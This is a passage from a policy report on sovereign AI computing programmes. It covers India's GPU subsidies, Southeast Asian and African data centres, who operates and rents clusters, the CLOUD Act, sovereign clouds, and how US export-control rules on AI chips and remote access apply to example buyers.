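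The bidders include the Indian companies Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta. They buy, own and operate the chips, which come from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. The lowest bids in the first three rounds averaged about 115 rupees ($1.30) per GPU-hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Users pay about 65 rupees, so the subsidy covers a little over 40 per cent of the bid price.

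By August 2026 the mission listed more than 38,000 GPUs. Syed and colleagues overstate by describing an earlier total of 34,381 as "deployed". In the first round the government approved ten companies "to procure and supply" 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 H100s. Approval shows only that a company has promised to make the chips available, and the company may already be renting the same chips to other customers.

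The GPU-hours the state has approved give a better idea of use. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects. Spread over 38,000 GPUs, that is only about ten days per GPU. The total would be enough to pretrain A.X K1 three to five times.

The 9.3 million hours probably don't include usage by the largest users. The government separately supports 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, and in 2025 it promised one of the developers, Sarvam AI, 4,096 H100s for six months. That alone comes to nearly 18 million hours. Sarvam has since released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

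Still, demand is weaker than the government hoped. A senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government is therefore likely to encourage the providers to sell computing to customers worldwide at commercial prices. This would keep the providers in business, but foreign companies would be using some of India's "sovereign" GPUs.

The next round is for 10,000 GPUs, and the state plans to buy five years of time in advance and distribute it to applicants. If it bought every hour, it would have 438 million GPU-hours, 47 times what it has approved for the 237 projects. At 115 rupees each, they would cost about 50 billion rupees, nearly half of the mission's budget, so the government will need a lower price, fewer hours or more money.

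Sahdev objects to subsidising computing at all, because chips lose value quickly and competition makes computing cheaper without public help. Under the original Indian scheme, the providers bore most of the risk of chips losing value, since the state paid only for hours that somebody used. The five-year purchase would move that risk to the taxpayer. South Korea paid as much per H100e in 2026 as in 2025, which is some evidence against Sahdev's assumption that prices always fall fast.

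India has also ordered a machine of its own, a system of about 1.1 exaflops for a government data centre in Delhi. That is equivalent to between 550 and 1,100 H100s, depending on the number format used for the figure. India's 40 scientific supercomputers had a combined 68 petaflops in September 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). About 1,000 H100s can match that total in high-precision arithmetic.

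| | Japan's cloud subsidies | South Korea's purchases | IndiaAI Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state pays for | Up to half of the equipment | The chips and their installation | Part of the hourly price |
| Title to the chips | Cloud companies | Probably the state | Providers |
| Operator | Cloud companies | Korean cloud companies | Providers |
| Who chooses the users | Cloud companies | The state, for about three-quarters | The state, for subsidised hours |
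| Chips, late 2026 | At least 12,000 running at SoftBank and Sakura | 13,100 running | Over 38,000 registered; number running unknown |

The US has much the same control over all three programmes. It can refuse the next shipment, but it has no American operator on site. The South Korean government can reassign a GPU from one user to another, while the Japanese and Indian governments would first have to persuade or pay the owner.

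### Southeast Asia: hosting other people's chips

Companies have far more computing capacity in Southeast Asia than governments do, and much of it serves foreign customers. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed only cautiously in 2022. Developers moved to Johor, in Malaysia, where land and power were cheaper. By late 2024 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had announced about $17 billion of investment in Malaysia. That total overstates the investment in AI computing, since Amazon's share runs to 2038 and much of the money is for ordinary cloud services.

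State programmes are far smaller. Singapore, the richest country in the region, set aside up to S$500 million (about $370 million) in 2024 to secure AI computing for its researchers and companies. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 Huawei accelerators, but the government withdrew the announcement within about a day.

A foreign developer might own a typical large site in Johor, while an American cloud company operates it and a Chinese internet company is the tenant. The Malaysian government owns none of the chips and has no right to computing time. A Malaysian university that wants to train a model there has to pay the market price. Such a site would also fail CNAS's test for a sovereign project, because no public body funds the computing or is a party to the deal.

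Hosting data centres gives a government some power. Officials in Johor rejected nearly a third of data-centre applications in 2024 to protect water and electricity supplies, and Malaysia could attach conditions to future approvals, such as a share of computing for local researchers. But this power is strongest before construction. Afterwards, the government can tax a data centre, inspect it or cut its electricity, but none of these would give Malaysian researchers a working cluster.

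The US concern about Chinese tenants applies more to these hosted sites than to the state programmes. Some chips may also go missing. American officials have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in the region, over possible diversion of chips to China. The number of chips in Malaysia is therefore a poor measure of Malaysian sovereignty, and including them in a total for sovereign programmes would be a mistake.

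### Brazil and Africa

Brazil has a national plan but little public AI computing so far. In 2024 the government announced 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) for AI over four years, including about 1.8 billion reais ($330 million) for a supercomputer that it hoped would be among the world's five most powerful. JUPITER, which ranked fifth in November 2026, had a hardware contract of $315 million, so the goal was conceivable. But Brazil would need JUPITER's unusually low prices, and the top five will be faster by the time its machine is ready. Elsewhere in Latin America, CNAS lists Chile's Latam-GPT, which is a project to build a model, not a computing cluster.

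African governments have the widest gap between their AI ambitions and their hardware. Forty-nine countries endorsed a declaration in Kigali that called for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, according to Syed and colleagues. The University of Cape Town's shared computing project has a grant of $4.2 million. At H100 prices, the grant would buy at most about 110 chips with their servers and network, and it also has to pay for storage. The university hasn't disclosed how many chips it will install.

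Cape Town aims to serve about 100 researchers in the first year and 300 at five or more institutions by the third, when its 110 chips would provide about one for every three researchers. Sharing makes sense at this scale because few researchers would keep a GPU busy all year, and one technical team can look after the machines for everyone. The university would own and run the system, which would give it more day-to-day control than a customer of an American cloud company has.

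Larger African sites tend to be commercial, and some have US government funding. The US International Development Finance Corporation invested $300 million in Africa Data Centres, and Syed and colleagues credit the investment with creating 31.3 megawatts of capacity. That could power about 15,000 H100s if all of it went to AI servers, but these are general-purpose data centres and most of their customers need ordinary servers.

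## Identifying who operates the data centre and who rents it

Oracle runs the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud for the government department that owns it. US courts can in practice compel Oracle but not the department. In South Korea, Korean companies run the GPUs that the state bought, and the US government has no one on site it can give orders to. An analyst can't see this difference from the clusters' locations alone, so the next step is to identify the operator and then the tenants.

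### Two governments, one building

When a data centre has a foreign operator, the host government can claim authority over it under the territorial principle, and the operator's home government under the nationality principle. In the invented example of a 10,000-GPU cluster, the host government can cut off the power or seize the machines. The US government can't do either, but it can send a legal order to the American cloud company's head office, where engineers may be able to carry it out remotely. If the host country's law forbids what the US order requires, the company has to break one of the two laws.

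Richardson and colleagues expect Washington would probably have to negotiate such claims with host countries. They add that China also compels its companies to hand over data stored abroad. A Huawei-run cloud in Africa therefore gives Beijing the same kind of claim that an Amazon-run cloud gives Washington.

### What a government can do through an operator

Operators keep billing records that show which account used which chips and for how long. An official can learn a lot from these records without reading the customer's data. A training run like the one for SK Telecom's A.X K1 would appear as more than a thousand GPUs in use for 73 days. Richardson and colleagues draw on an earlier proposal that operators use such records to verify AI companies' promises about their computing.

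Governments can also require operators to check who their customers are. In January 2026, BIS published a rule in the Federal Register that allowed some chip sales to China only if the recipient screened remote users to keep out prohibited parties. The November 2026 chip rule requires operators to know where each large customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

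The US government's most abrupt power is to make an American company refuse service. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*), it switched both models off for everyone that day. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July (*Fable's Return and Fallout*).

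*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models. The case doesn't directly test what would happen to a rented cluster, because Anthropic was selling the use of a model and its other models kept working. But it shows that an American company can cut off customers worldwide within hours of an order. It also shows that customer records matter to the customers themselves, because a company that can't tell whom an order covers may have to cut off everyone.

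Restricting where a model runs can keep data in a region, but it doesn't change the nationality of the company that provides the service. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes tools from Amazon, Google and Anthropic that let customers set this restriction. Anthropic's setting had two options, "us" and "global".

### What the CLOUD Act compels

European arguments about American operators usually involve the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018. Two years earlier, an appeals court had ruled that US warrants could not compel Microsoft to hand over communications it stored in Ireland. The Act reversed this by requiring providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it.

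The legal scholars Swire and Daskal explain the limits on what US prosecutors can demand from a provider in a guide for readers outside the US. Prosecutors can get basic information about a subscriber with a subpoena. For records such as who contacted whom, they need a court order based on specific facts that indicate the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. For the content of communications, they need a warrant from an independent judge, who must find probable cause that someone committed a crime and that the data are evidence of it. The provider can challenge a demand, for example because it conflicts with another country's law.

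In the invented cluster, an American prosecutor investigating fraud could therefore seek a warrant for the hospital group's messages on the cloud company's servers. A warrant might also cover a copy of the French company's model, if a judge accepted that it was evidence. The prosecutor could not use the Act to search the hospital's files in the hope of finding something. Because the Act is about evidence, the prosecutor would need some other authority to make the operator close the hospital's account.

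The Act doesn't cover intelligence gathering or civil lawsuits either. US intelligence agencies make their requests under different laws, so a ministry that fears American spying learns little about its exposure from the safeguards for criminal warrants.

Under the Act, US prosecutors can't demand data from a European company that operates only outside the United States. Once the national telecoms company had taken over the hypothetical cluster, prosecutors would have to ask the host government for help, which is slow. A European cloud company with American customers has less protection, because US courts consider how much business a company does in the United States.

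The US Department of Justice maintains that the Act gave law enforcement no new authority and did not change which companies come under US jurisdiction. Swire and Daskal broadly agree, since they think the government would have won the Microsoft case in the Supreme Court anyway. Whether the power is new matters less to European customers, because even a narrow power applies to data in France if an American company controls the data. Consistent with that account, Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee to keep data stored in France from US authorities, according to the newsletter *Sovereign Compute*.

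### How many foreign data centres have American operators

Richardson and colleagues began their review of 775 projects in mid-2024 by asking Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers, sovereign clouds or partnerships with large companies. They reviewed the sources by hand and searched Google and industry databases where Perplexity found nothing clear. The projects they found were in 123 countries and worth $360 billion.

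The study counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there. Few projects disclosed their chips, so the study used investment as a stand-in for computing power.

| Operator | All projects | Investment in all projects | AI projects | Investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
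| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies tend to run the expensive projects. They were the only identified operators, by investment, in 26 countries, against eight for Chinese companies.

Because the operators of some AI investment are unidentified, the American share could be anywhere from 56 per cent, if none of that investment had an American operator, to 81 per cent, if all of it did. The domestic share could be from 19 to 44 per cent.

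Richardson and colleagues think they may have underestimated the American role, because US companies account for about three-quarters of the investment with a known operator. An overestimate seems at least as likely, because a press release about a deal with a company such as Microsoft will name the operator, while a government that runs its own data centre may never announce one. The search question also mentioned partnerships with large companies, which could have biased the sample towards American ones.

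Investment is also a rough measure of computing. South Korea's 2026 GPUs cost about twelve times as much each as JUPITER's, so a dollar can buy far more computing in one project than in another. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the big Gulf deals and the EU's gigafactory programme.

"Operator" covers very different businesses. The study's starting list of American operators includes Equinix, which mostly rents space and power to companies that bring their own servers. An order to Equinix could cut off a customer's electricity, but Equinix usually could not read the customer's files. An order to Amazon could affect both the customer's electricity and its files.

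The paper also has a global estimate. Richardson and colleagues take a figure from Synergy Research Group that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, and add the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

On this estimate, the US could claim jurisdiction over 76 per cent of world capacity. If every unidentified operator were American, that share would be 93 per cent. Data on Chinese projects are scarce, so the true share could also be lower. Synergy's figure covers the data centres of the largest cloud companies, many of which do mostly ordinary computing, so the 76 per cent does not measure a share of the world's accelerators.

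American companies had some role, whether as operator, owner, funder or supplier, in 93 per cent of AI investment. Every AI project for which GPU information was available used American designs. So for much of the investment without an American operator, US control depends on the supply of equipment. More recent CNAS data also show American companies involved in most sovereign infrastructure projects, at nearly every level from chips to cloud platforms, though a company that sold the servers doesn't necessarily run them.

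### The Oxford census of cloud regions

Hawkins and colleagues, most of them at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted "cloud regions", groups of large data centres that a provider links together. They covered nine providers that together had about 70 per cent of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the US; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China; and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe.

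According to ITPro, 132 of 225 regions had accelerators. Nine of the 33 host countries had only chips suited to running trained models. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which summarises the results, reports that only the US and China had accelerators from domestic suppliers.

The census's three questions, about territory, provider and chip vendor, are useful for any cluster. JUPITER is easy to classify, since its territory and provider are European and its chip vendor is American. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud is harder because the census treats a cloud's owner as its operator. That works for Amazon or Alibaba, but not when a government owns the system and Oracle operates it, so an analyst of sovereign programmes needs to ask separately who owns the system and who operates it.

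The census is also a poor measure of size. It found 27 AI regions in the EU and 26 in the United States, although the US has far more AI computing. The OECD continues the work with smaller units called availability zones, and classifies each zone by its best GPU. A zone with a few old A100s gets the same top grade as one with thousands of B300s. The OECD's data don't yet cover Oracle or CoreWeave, which operate or will operate several of the clusters most relevant to this report.

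### What a sovereign cloud protects against

The World Bank estimates that the US accounts for 87 per cent of global cloud computing exports. American cloud companies therefore have a lot to lose if foreign governments decide that an American operator is too risky. *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many governments now insist on full operational control, and some on majority local ownership. The companies have responded with "sovereign clouds", versions of their services with added protection against foreign governments, including the US government.

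In the mildest version, the American company stays in charge and adds technical controls. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw them at any time, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. A warrant served on Microsoft would produce only encrypted files. The protection is weaker while the customer is using the data, because an ordinary accelerator must process it in decrypted form. Confidential computing reduces that risk by isolating the data in protected hardware during processing. But customer-held keys do not protect the customer from losing the service if the US government orders Microsoft to stop it.

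Amazon plans to spend €7.8 billion on its European Sovereign Cloud, which is physically separate from its other clouds. German subsidiaries own the cloud, and only EU residents working in the EU operate it. But Amazon still owns the subsidiaries, so an American court might decide that the parent company controls the data. Its decision could depend on details such as whether anyone at Amazon's Seattle headquarters can log in or give the German managers instructions.

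In France, French companies run clouds built on American technology. Thales owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's software, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. US prosecutors would have a much harder time getting data from these clouds because there is no American operator to serve with a warrant. The US government could still order Google or Microsoft to stop sending updates. If it did, the clouds would probably keep running for a while, with growing security problems.

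Disconnected clouds offer the most protection. Google and Microsoft sell systems that run in a customer's own building with no link to the provider's global network, and local staff with security clearance manage them. Defence and intelligence agencies are the main buyers. Meinhardt and colleagues question how isolated some of these systems really are, given how deeply European defence agencies depend on Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

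Oracle sells sovereign clouds too, according to the CSIS paper, which The Republic of Agora (2025) reprinted. The large American companies' products range from software controls on an ordinary public cloud to private systems in government buildings. A buyer therefore has to look at each feature separately.

| Feature | Can US authorities get the data through a US company? | Can Washington have the service stopped? |
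|---|---|---|
| Local data centre | Yes | Yes |
| Local subsidiary of a US company | Probably, if the parent controls the data | Probably |
| Local staff only | Possibly, but the staff may refuse | Possibly, but the staff may refuse |
| Customer-held keys | Mostly in encrypted form | Yes |
| Local company as operator | Only if a US company still has access | Not directly, but it can stop updates |
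| Disconnected system | Only if a US company has access or a copy | Not remotely, but it can stop updates and repairs |

None of these features affects Washington's power to refuse the next delivery of chips.

More protection also costs more. CSIS warns that restrictive sovereign clouds need continued investment and may not achieve their goals, and cites an early version of Germany's Cloud Deutschland and Europe's Gaia-X project as failures. A defence ministry may reasonably pay for a disconnected system, but one probably isn't necessary for a tourist board's chatbot.

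### OpenAI's country partnerships and the value of a lease

Even if a government finds a local operator for a cluster, most of the computing may go to an American tenant. Such arrangements have become more common since OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 to extend its Stargate data-centre project abroad. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 national initiatives under the programme in June 2026. About half involved Stargate, six were only about education, and the one in Australia involved computing outside Stargate.

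In the infrastructure deals, OpenAI works with governments and local companies to finance data centres that can run its models in the host country. The country gets local data storage and versions of ChatGPT adapted to its languages and public services. It doesn't get the model itself, and can't inspect or retrain it independently. Countries with little capital can offer other things in return for access, as Iceland did with language data.

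OpenAI can also withdraw from projects, as it showed when it shelved Stargate UK on its own initiative and distanced itself from a large project in Norway. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that it may be retreating from the Stargate model abroad, or trying to look financially disciplined before a stock market listing.

Leaving a lease is much cheaper than abandoning a data centre. At Epoch AI's prices, a company that bought 10,000 H100s with their servers and network would spend about $376 million to $513 million before running anything. Renting the same chips non-stop for a year at the $1.30 an hour that Indian providers bid would cost $114 million, including electricity. The rent would take 3.3 to 4.5 years to reach the purchase price, and by then many of the chips would be near the end of their useful lives. If the tenant could leave after a year, the owner would have to find another customer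 for ageing chips, so large leases often require a minimum payment for several years.

A lease also lets an American developer use a site where someone else has already obtained the land, permits and grid connection. In return, the developer gives up the right to sell the chips or move them home, and it may have to leave when the lease ends.

An American tenant gives Washington a much weaker safeguard than an American operator. The US government could order OpenAI to stop using a foreign cluster, but the chips would stay where they are and the owner could rent them to someone else. While the lease lasts, the American tenant keeps other users off its share of the machines, but it cannot see what other tenants are doing or remove them. The same applies at Stargate UAE and xAI's planned Saudi site wherever the American company is only a tenant.

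### Reading the contract

An analyst with access to the operating contract and the leases should look for the answers to these questions:

- Which company signs as operator, and where is its ultimate parent? A local name may belong to an American subsidiary.
- Who has the administrator accounts and encryption keys? Someone with both can usually read the data and stop the service.
- When can the operator suspend a customer? A clause about "applicable law" may include US law as well as the host country's.
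- Who checks the customers, and who can see the usage records? Look for any duty to report to BIS or to the host government.
- How much of the cluster has each tenant leased, and for how long? A tenant with 80 per cent of the chips for five years matters more than a dozen with monthly contracts.
- Can a tenant leave early or sublet? If it can sublet, the actual user may be a company that the contract doesn't name.
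- What happens when the operator leaves? The owner needs the passwords, the software licences and enough help to keep the machines running, or it may own 10,000 chips that it can't use.

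## Checking whether a delivery or a use needs US permission

Once an analyst knows who owns, runs and rents a cluster, the next step is to find out whether BIS had to approve the chips, and whether it has to approve what the tenants do with them. Six questions settle most cases:

1. Is the chip powerful enough for BIS to control?
2. Does US law apply to it if a foreign factory made it?
3. Which country is it going to?
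4. Where is the buyer's ultimate parent company based?
5. Who will use the computing?
6. Does an exception apply?

The destination, the parent company and the use are separate grounds for requiring a licence. A delivery to Germany can need one because of the buyer's parent, and a delivery to an American company can need one because of its tenants.

Several of the answers changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately while the public sends in comments.

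### How powerful the chip is

BIS lists controlled goods by code. AI accelerators come under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, so a complete server needs the same check as a bare chip. The main criterion is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines in a technical note to 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. Data sheets normally count both operations already, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Like the H100-equivalent, TPP leaves out sparsity.

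An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It runs at half that speed with 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts.

BIS places a data-centre chip in its strictest category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also qualifies if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. Even Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992, so practically any accelerator a government would buy for a new AI cluster is over the limit.

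According to the Federal Register, BIS agreed in a January 2026 rule to consider sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but the MI325X comes to about 20,900 under the formula, so BIS probably chose the limit to fit it.

Companies that design their own chips face a related check, because factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless there is evidence that it isn't. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when AI chips need a licence to be exported to the designer's country. A Brazilian or Malaysian company would therefore find it harder to have its own chip made by TSMC.

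### Chips from foreign factories

US law applies to the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which has two parts.

One part of the test concerns how the chip was made. The chip must be of a controlled type, and it must be the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, such as chip-design programs, or of a factory whose essential equipment is itself the product of US technology. TSMC's factories use American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, so an advanced accelerator made there meets this part of the test even if a European company designed it.

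The other part concerns where the chip is going. In 2022 the rule for AI chips covered those bound for China. BIS widened the rule in 2023 and extended it to every country in January 2025. Morrison Foerster points out that the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide scope but removed most of the January 2025 rule.

So the US claims jurisdiction over essentially every advanced Nvidia accelerator in the world, but it doesn't require a licence for each one. Chips that go from Taiwan to Jülich, for example, don't need one. But because they are still under US jurisdiction, Jülich would need a licence to sell them to a Malaysian company, since the sale would be a re-export. And if BIS decided to require licences for Germany, it wouldn't have to extend its jurisdiction first.

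Under the *de minimis* rule, a product made abroad is usually outside US controls if controlled American content makes up no more than a quarter of its value, or a tenth for a few destinations. The new control on data centres doesn't allow this exemption, so a company that knows the chips will go to a prohibited use can't avoid the control because the server containing them has foreign parts.

### Where the chips are going

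In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for AI chips going to China. It controlled only chips that combined high computing performance with very fast links to other chips, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, with slower links, for Chinese customers. BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule dropped the link-speed test and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, from which chips might travel on to China. These countries, which included Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kazakhstan, were in group D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) or D:5 (arms embargoes).

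The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have gone much further. It required a licence for the whole world and then sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | What they could receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US and 18 allies, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea | No national cap |
| 2 | Most others, including Brazil, India, Malaysia, Poland, Singapore and the UAE | 790 million TPP per country over 2025–27, or about 50,000 H100s |
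| 3 | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Almost nothing |

Tier 2 countries could receive some chips beyond the national cap. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without it counting towards the cap. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* also describes two kinds of approved operator. "Universal" operators, from the US and certain allies, could build data centres around the world with a single authorisation, while "national" operators could build only in specified places. Without one of these authorisations, G42 could not have filled its first two buildings in Abu Dhabi, which have space for three to four times the national cap.

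Companies generally had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. But BIS left the text in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed most of it, including a control on the weights of advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training).

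Now that the tiers and caps are gone, chip orders need a licence in roughly the same countries as in 2023, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS described these five as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Germany, France, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India are not on the list, so most of the public programmes described earlier can still order chips without a licence. Singapore's research programme needs a licence, as does Brazil's planned national supercomputer if it uses American chips.

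The list can also grow quickly, because the Commerce Secretary can add any country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Under the Diffusion Rule, a government could at least look up its allowance for the next three years.

### Where the parent company is based

Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence for any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. Otherwise, a Chinese company could easily avoid the licence requirement for China by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary in another country.

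The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule cast doubt on this requirement, because the rule had rewritten parts of the older controls. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance to resolve the doubt. According to Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, BIS presented the requirement as having applied continuously since 2023. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* instead says that the administration had "left the door open" during the previous year, and that it is unclear how many chips went through. If BIS is right, sellers who delivered to such subsidiaries without a licence broke the law. In practice, the guidance applied going forward and did not require data centres to switch off or stop servicing the chips they already had.

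The parent company's address doesn't always identify the real customer, because a company can move its headquarters to Singapore while its owners stay in China. Under the November rule, data centres and exporters should therefore also investigate "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in D:5 countries.

### What the chips will be used for

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could rent them. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed in Johor, and only the results went to China.

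BIS has narrowed that position. Under the new section 744.24, renting out computing is still not an export in itself, but a chip seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Some press reports got this wrong. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), for example, describes restrictions on data centres located in the embargoed countries. "Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by avoiding questions.

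"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The table converts that into chips, using Nvidia's specifications:

| Chip | Format with the highest TPP | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8-bit | 624 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 8-bit | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |
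| B300 | 4-bit | 13,500 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 | 4-bit | 15,000 | 60,000 | 201 |

The newest Blackwells reach the threshold sooner than their H100-equivalents suggest. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s in the 8-bit comparison used earlier, but its fast 4-bit circuits raise its TPP to 3.8 times an H100's. A Chinese tenant can rent two full racks of 72 GB300s (8.6 million TPP) without triggering the rule, but a third rack triggers it by bringing the total to 13 million. A Rubin chip's 8-bit speed alone gives it a TPP of 140,000, so 86 chips are enough to trigger the rule.

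This threshold is low compared with the size of a commercial AI campus. The rule would make it hard for a Chinese company to train a frontier model abroad, but the company could still train a respectable national model. Training SK Telecom's A.X K1, for example, took between 74,752 and 112,128 chip-days on H200s. A company with 757 H200s, one fewer than the number that triggers the rule, could do the same run in 99 to 148 days.

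#### Linked data centres

BIS adds up the computing in "linked data centres", which share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's computing between them. Suppose a cloud company gives a Chinese customer access to 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Singapore. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the company needs a licence.

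A customer could still rent 500 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. These chips would be useful for running a finished model for the public, which needs little communication between sites, but much less useful for training one, which requires the chips to exchange results constantly.

Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It would also be prudent to count all these customers together, because BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another.

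#### Changes after delivery

The control also covers chips that are already installed. US rules treat a change in a chip's use or user as a "transfer", even if nobody moves the chip. If a data centre starts to provide computing above the threshold to Chinese companies, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original purchase.

Suppose the 10,000 GPUs in the invented cluster are H100s, and the hospital group gives up its fifth of them. If the operator rents those 2,000 chips to the local subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker, it needs permission from BIS because they total 31.7 million TPP. It needs permission even though the chips have been in the same racks for two years and the host country needs no licence to import them. The operator wouldn't need permission to rent the subsidiary only 700 of them.

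Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a licence, which works out to a deadline of 17 February 2027. Under the rule, those that do not will "face future export restrictions", which in effect threatens their next delivery. BIS will consider applications case by case, with no stated presumption for or against approval.

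Commercial recommender systems, which choose the next video or product to show someone, are exempt. This matters for Chinese online retailers and social media companies, which use a lot of computing abroad to make recommendations. Compliance will be difficult to check, though, because a tenant can use the same GPUs to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. Billing records show that the GPUs were in use, but may not show which task they were running.

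### Exceptions

Under the new rule's most valuable exception, exports to the five added countries need no licence if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The supplier must file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exception covers the destination requirement but not section 744.24. The typical large site in Johor described earlier had an American operator and a Chinese internet company as its tenant. The operator could import its chips without a licence for Malaysia but would still need one for the tenant, unless the tenant stayed below the threshold or ran only recommender systems.

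Amazon can expand in Malaysia or Brazil with a monthly report, while a state-owned cloud company there must apply to BIS for every order. The rule therefore makes sovereign compute harder to build in those countries than American-run compute, whether or not BIS intended this.

Approved recipients in the UAE have their own exemption under the July 2026 rule. Certain shipments that were on their way when the November rule took effect have a 30-day grace period.

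### The test applied to three buyers

Suppose the public research centre at Jülich, the Emirati company G42 and a Malaysian-owned cloud company each order 1,000 GB300s in December 2026.

| Question | Jülich | G42 | Malaysian cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does BIS control the chip? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does US law apply to it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the destination need a licence? | No | Yes, unless the recipient is exempt | Yes |
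| Is the parent in a D:5 country or Macau? | No | No | No |
| Do large Chinese tenants trigger section 744.24? | Not with its usual users | Not if it keeps its promises on China | Depends on its customers |
| Is there an exception? | Not needed | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Result | No licence | No licence if every end user is approved | Licence needed |

Jülich's case is the easiest, and only an unusual user would change the result. The largest EuroHPC grant for companies allows about 1,100 chips for three months, which is 17.4 million TPP on JUPITER's GH200s. If a German subsidiary of a Chinese company qualified for such a grant and used it that way, Jülich would need BIS permission to run the project on its own supercomputer.

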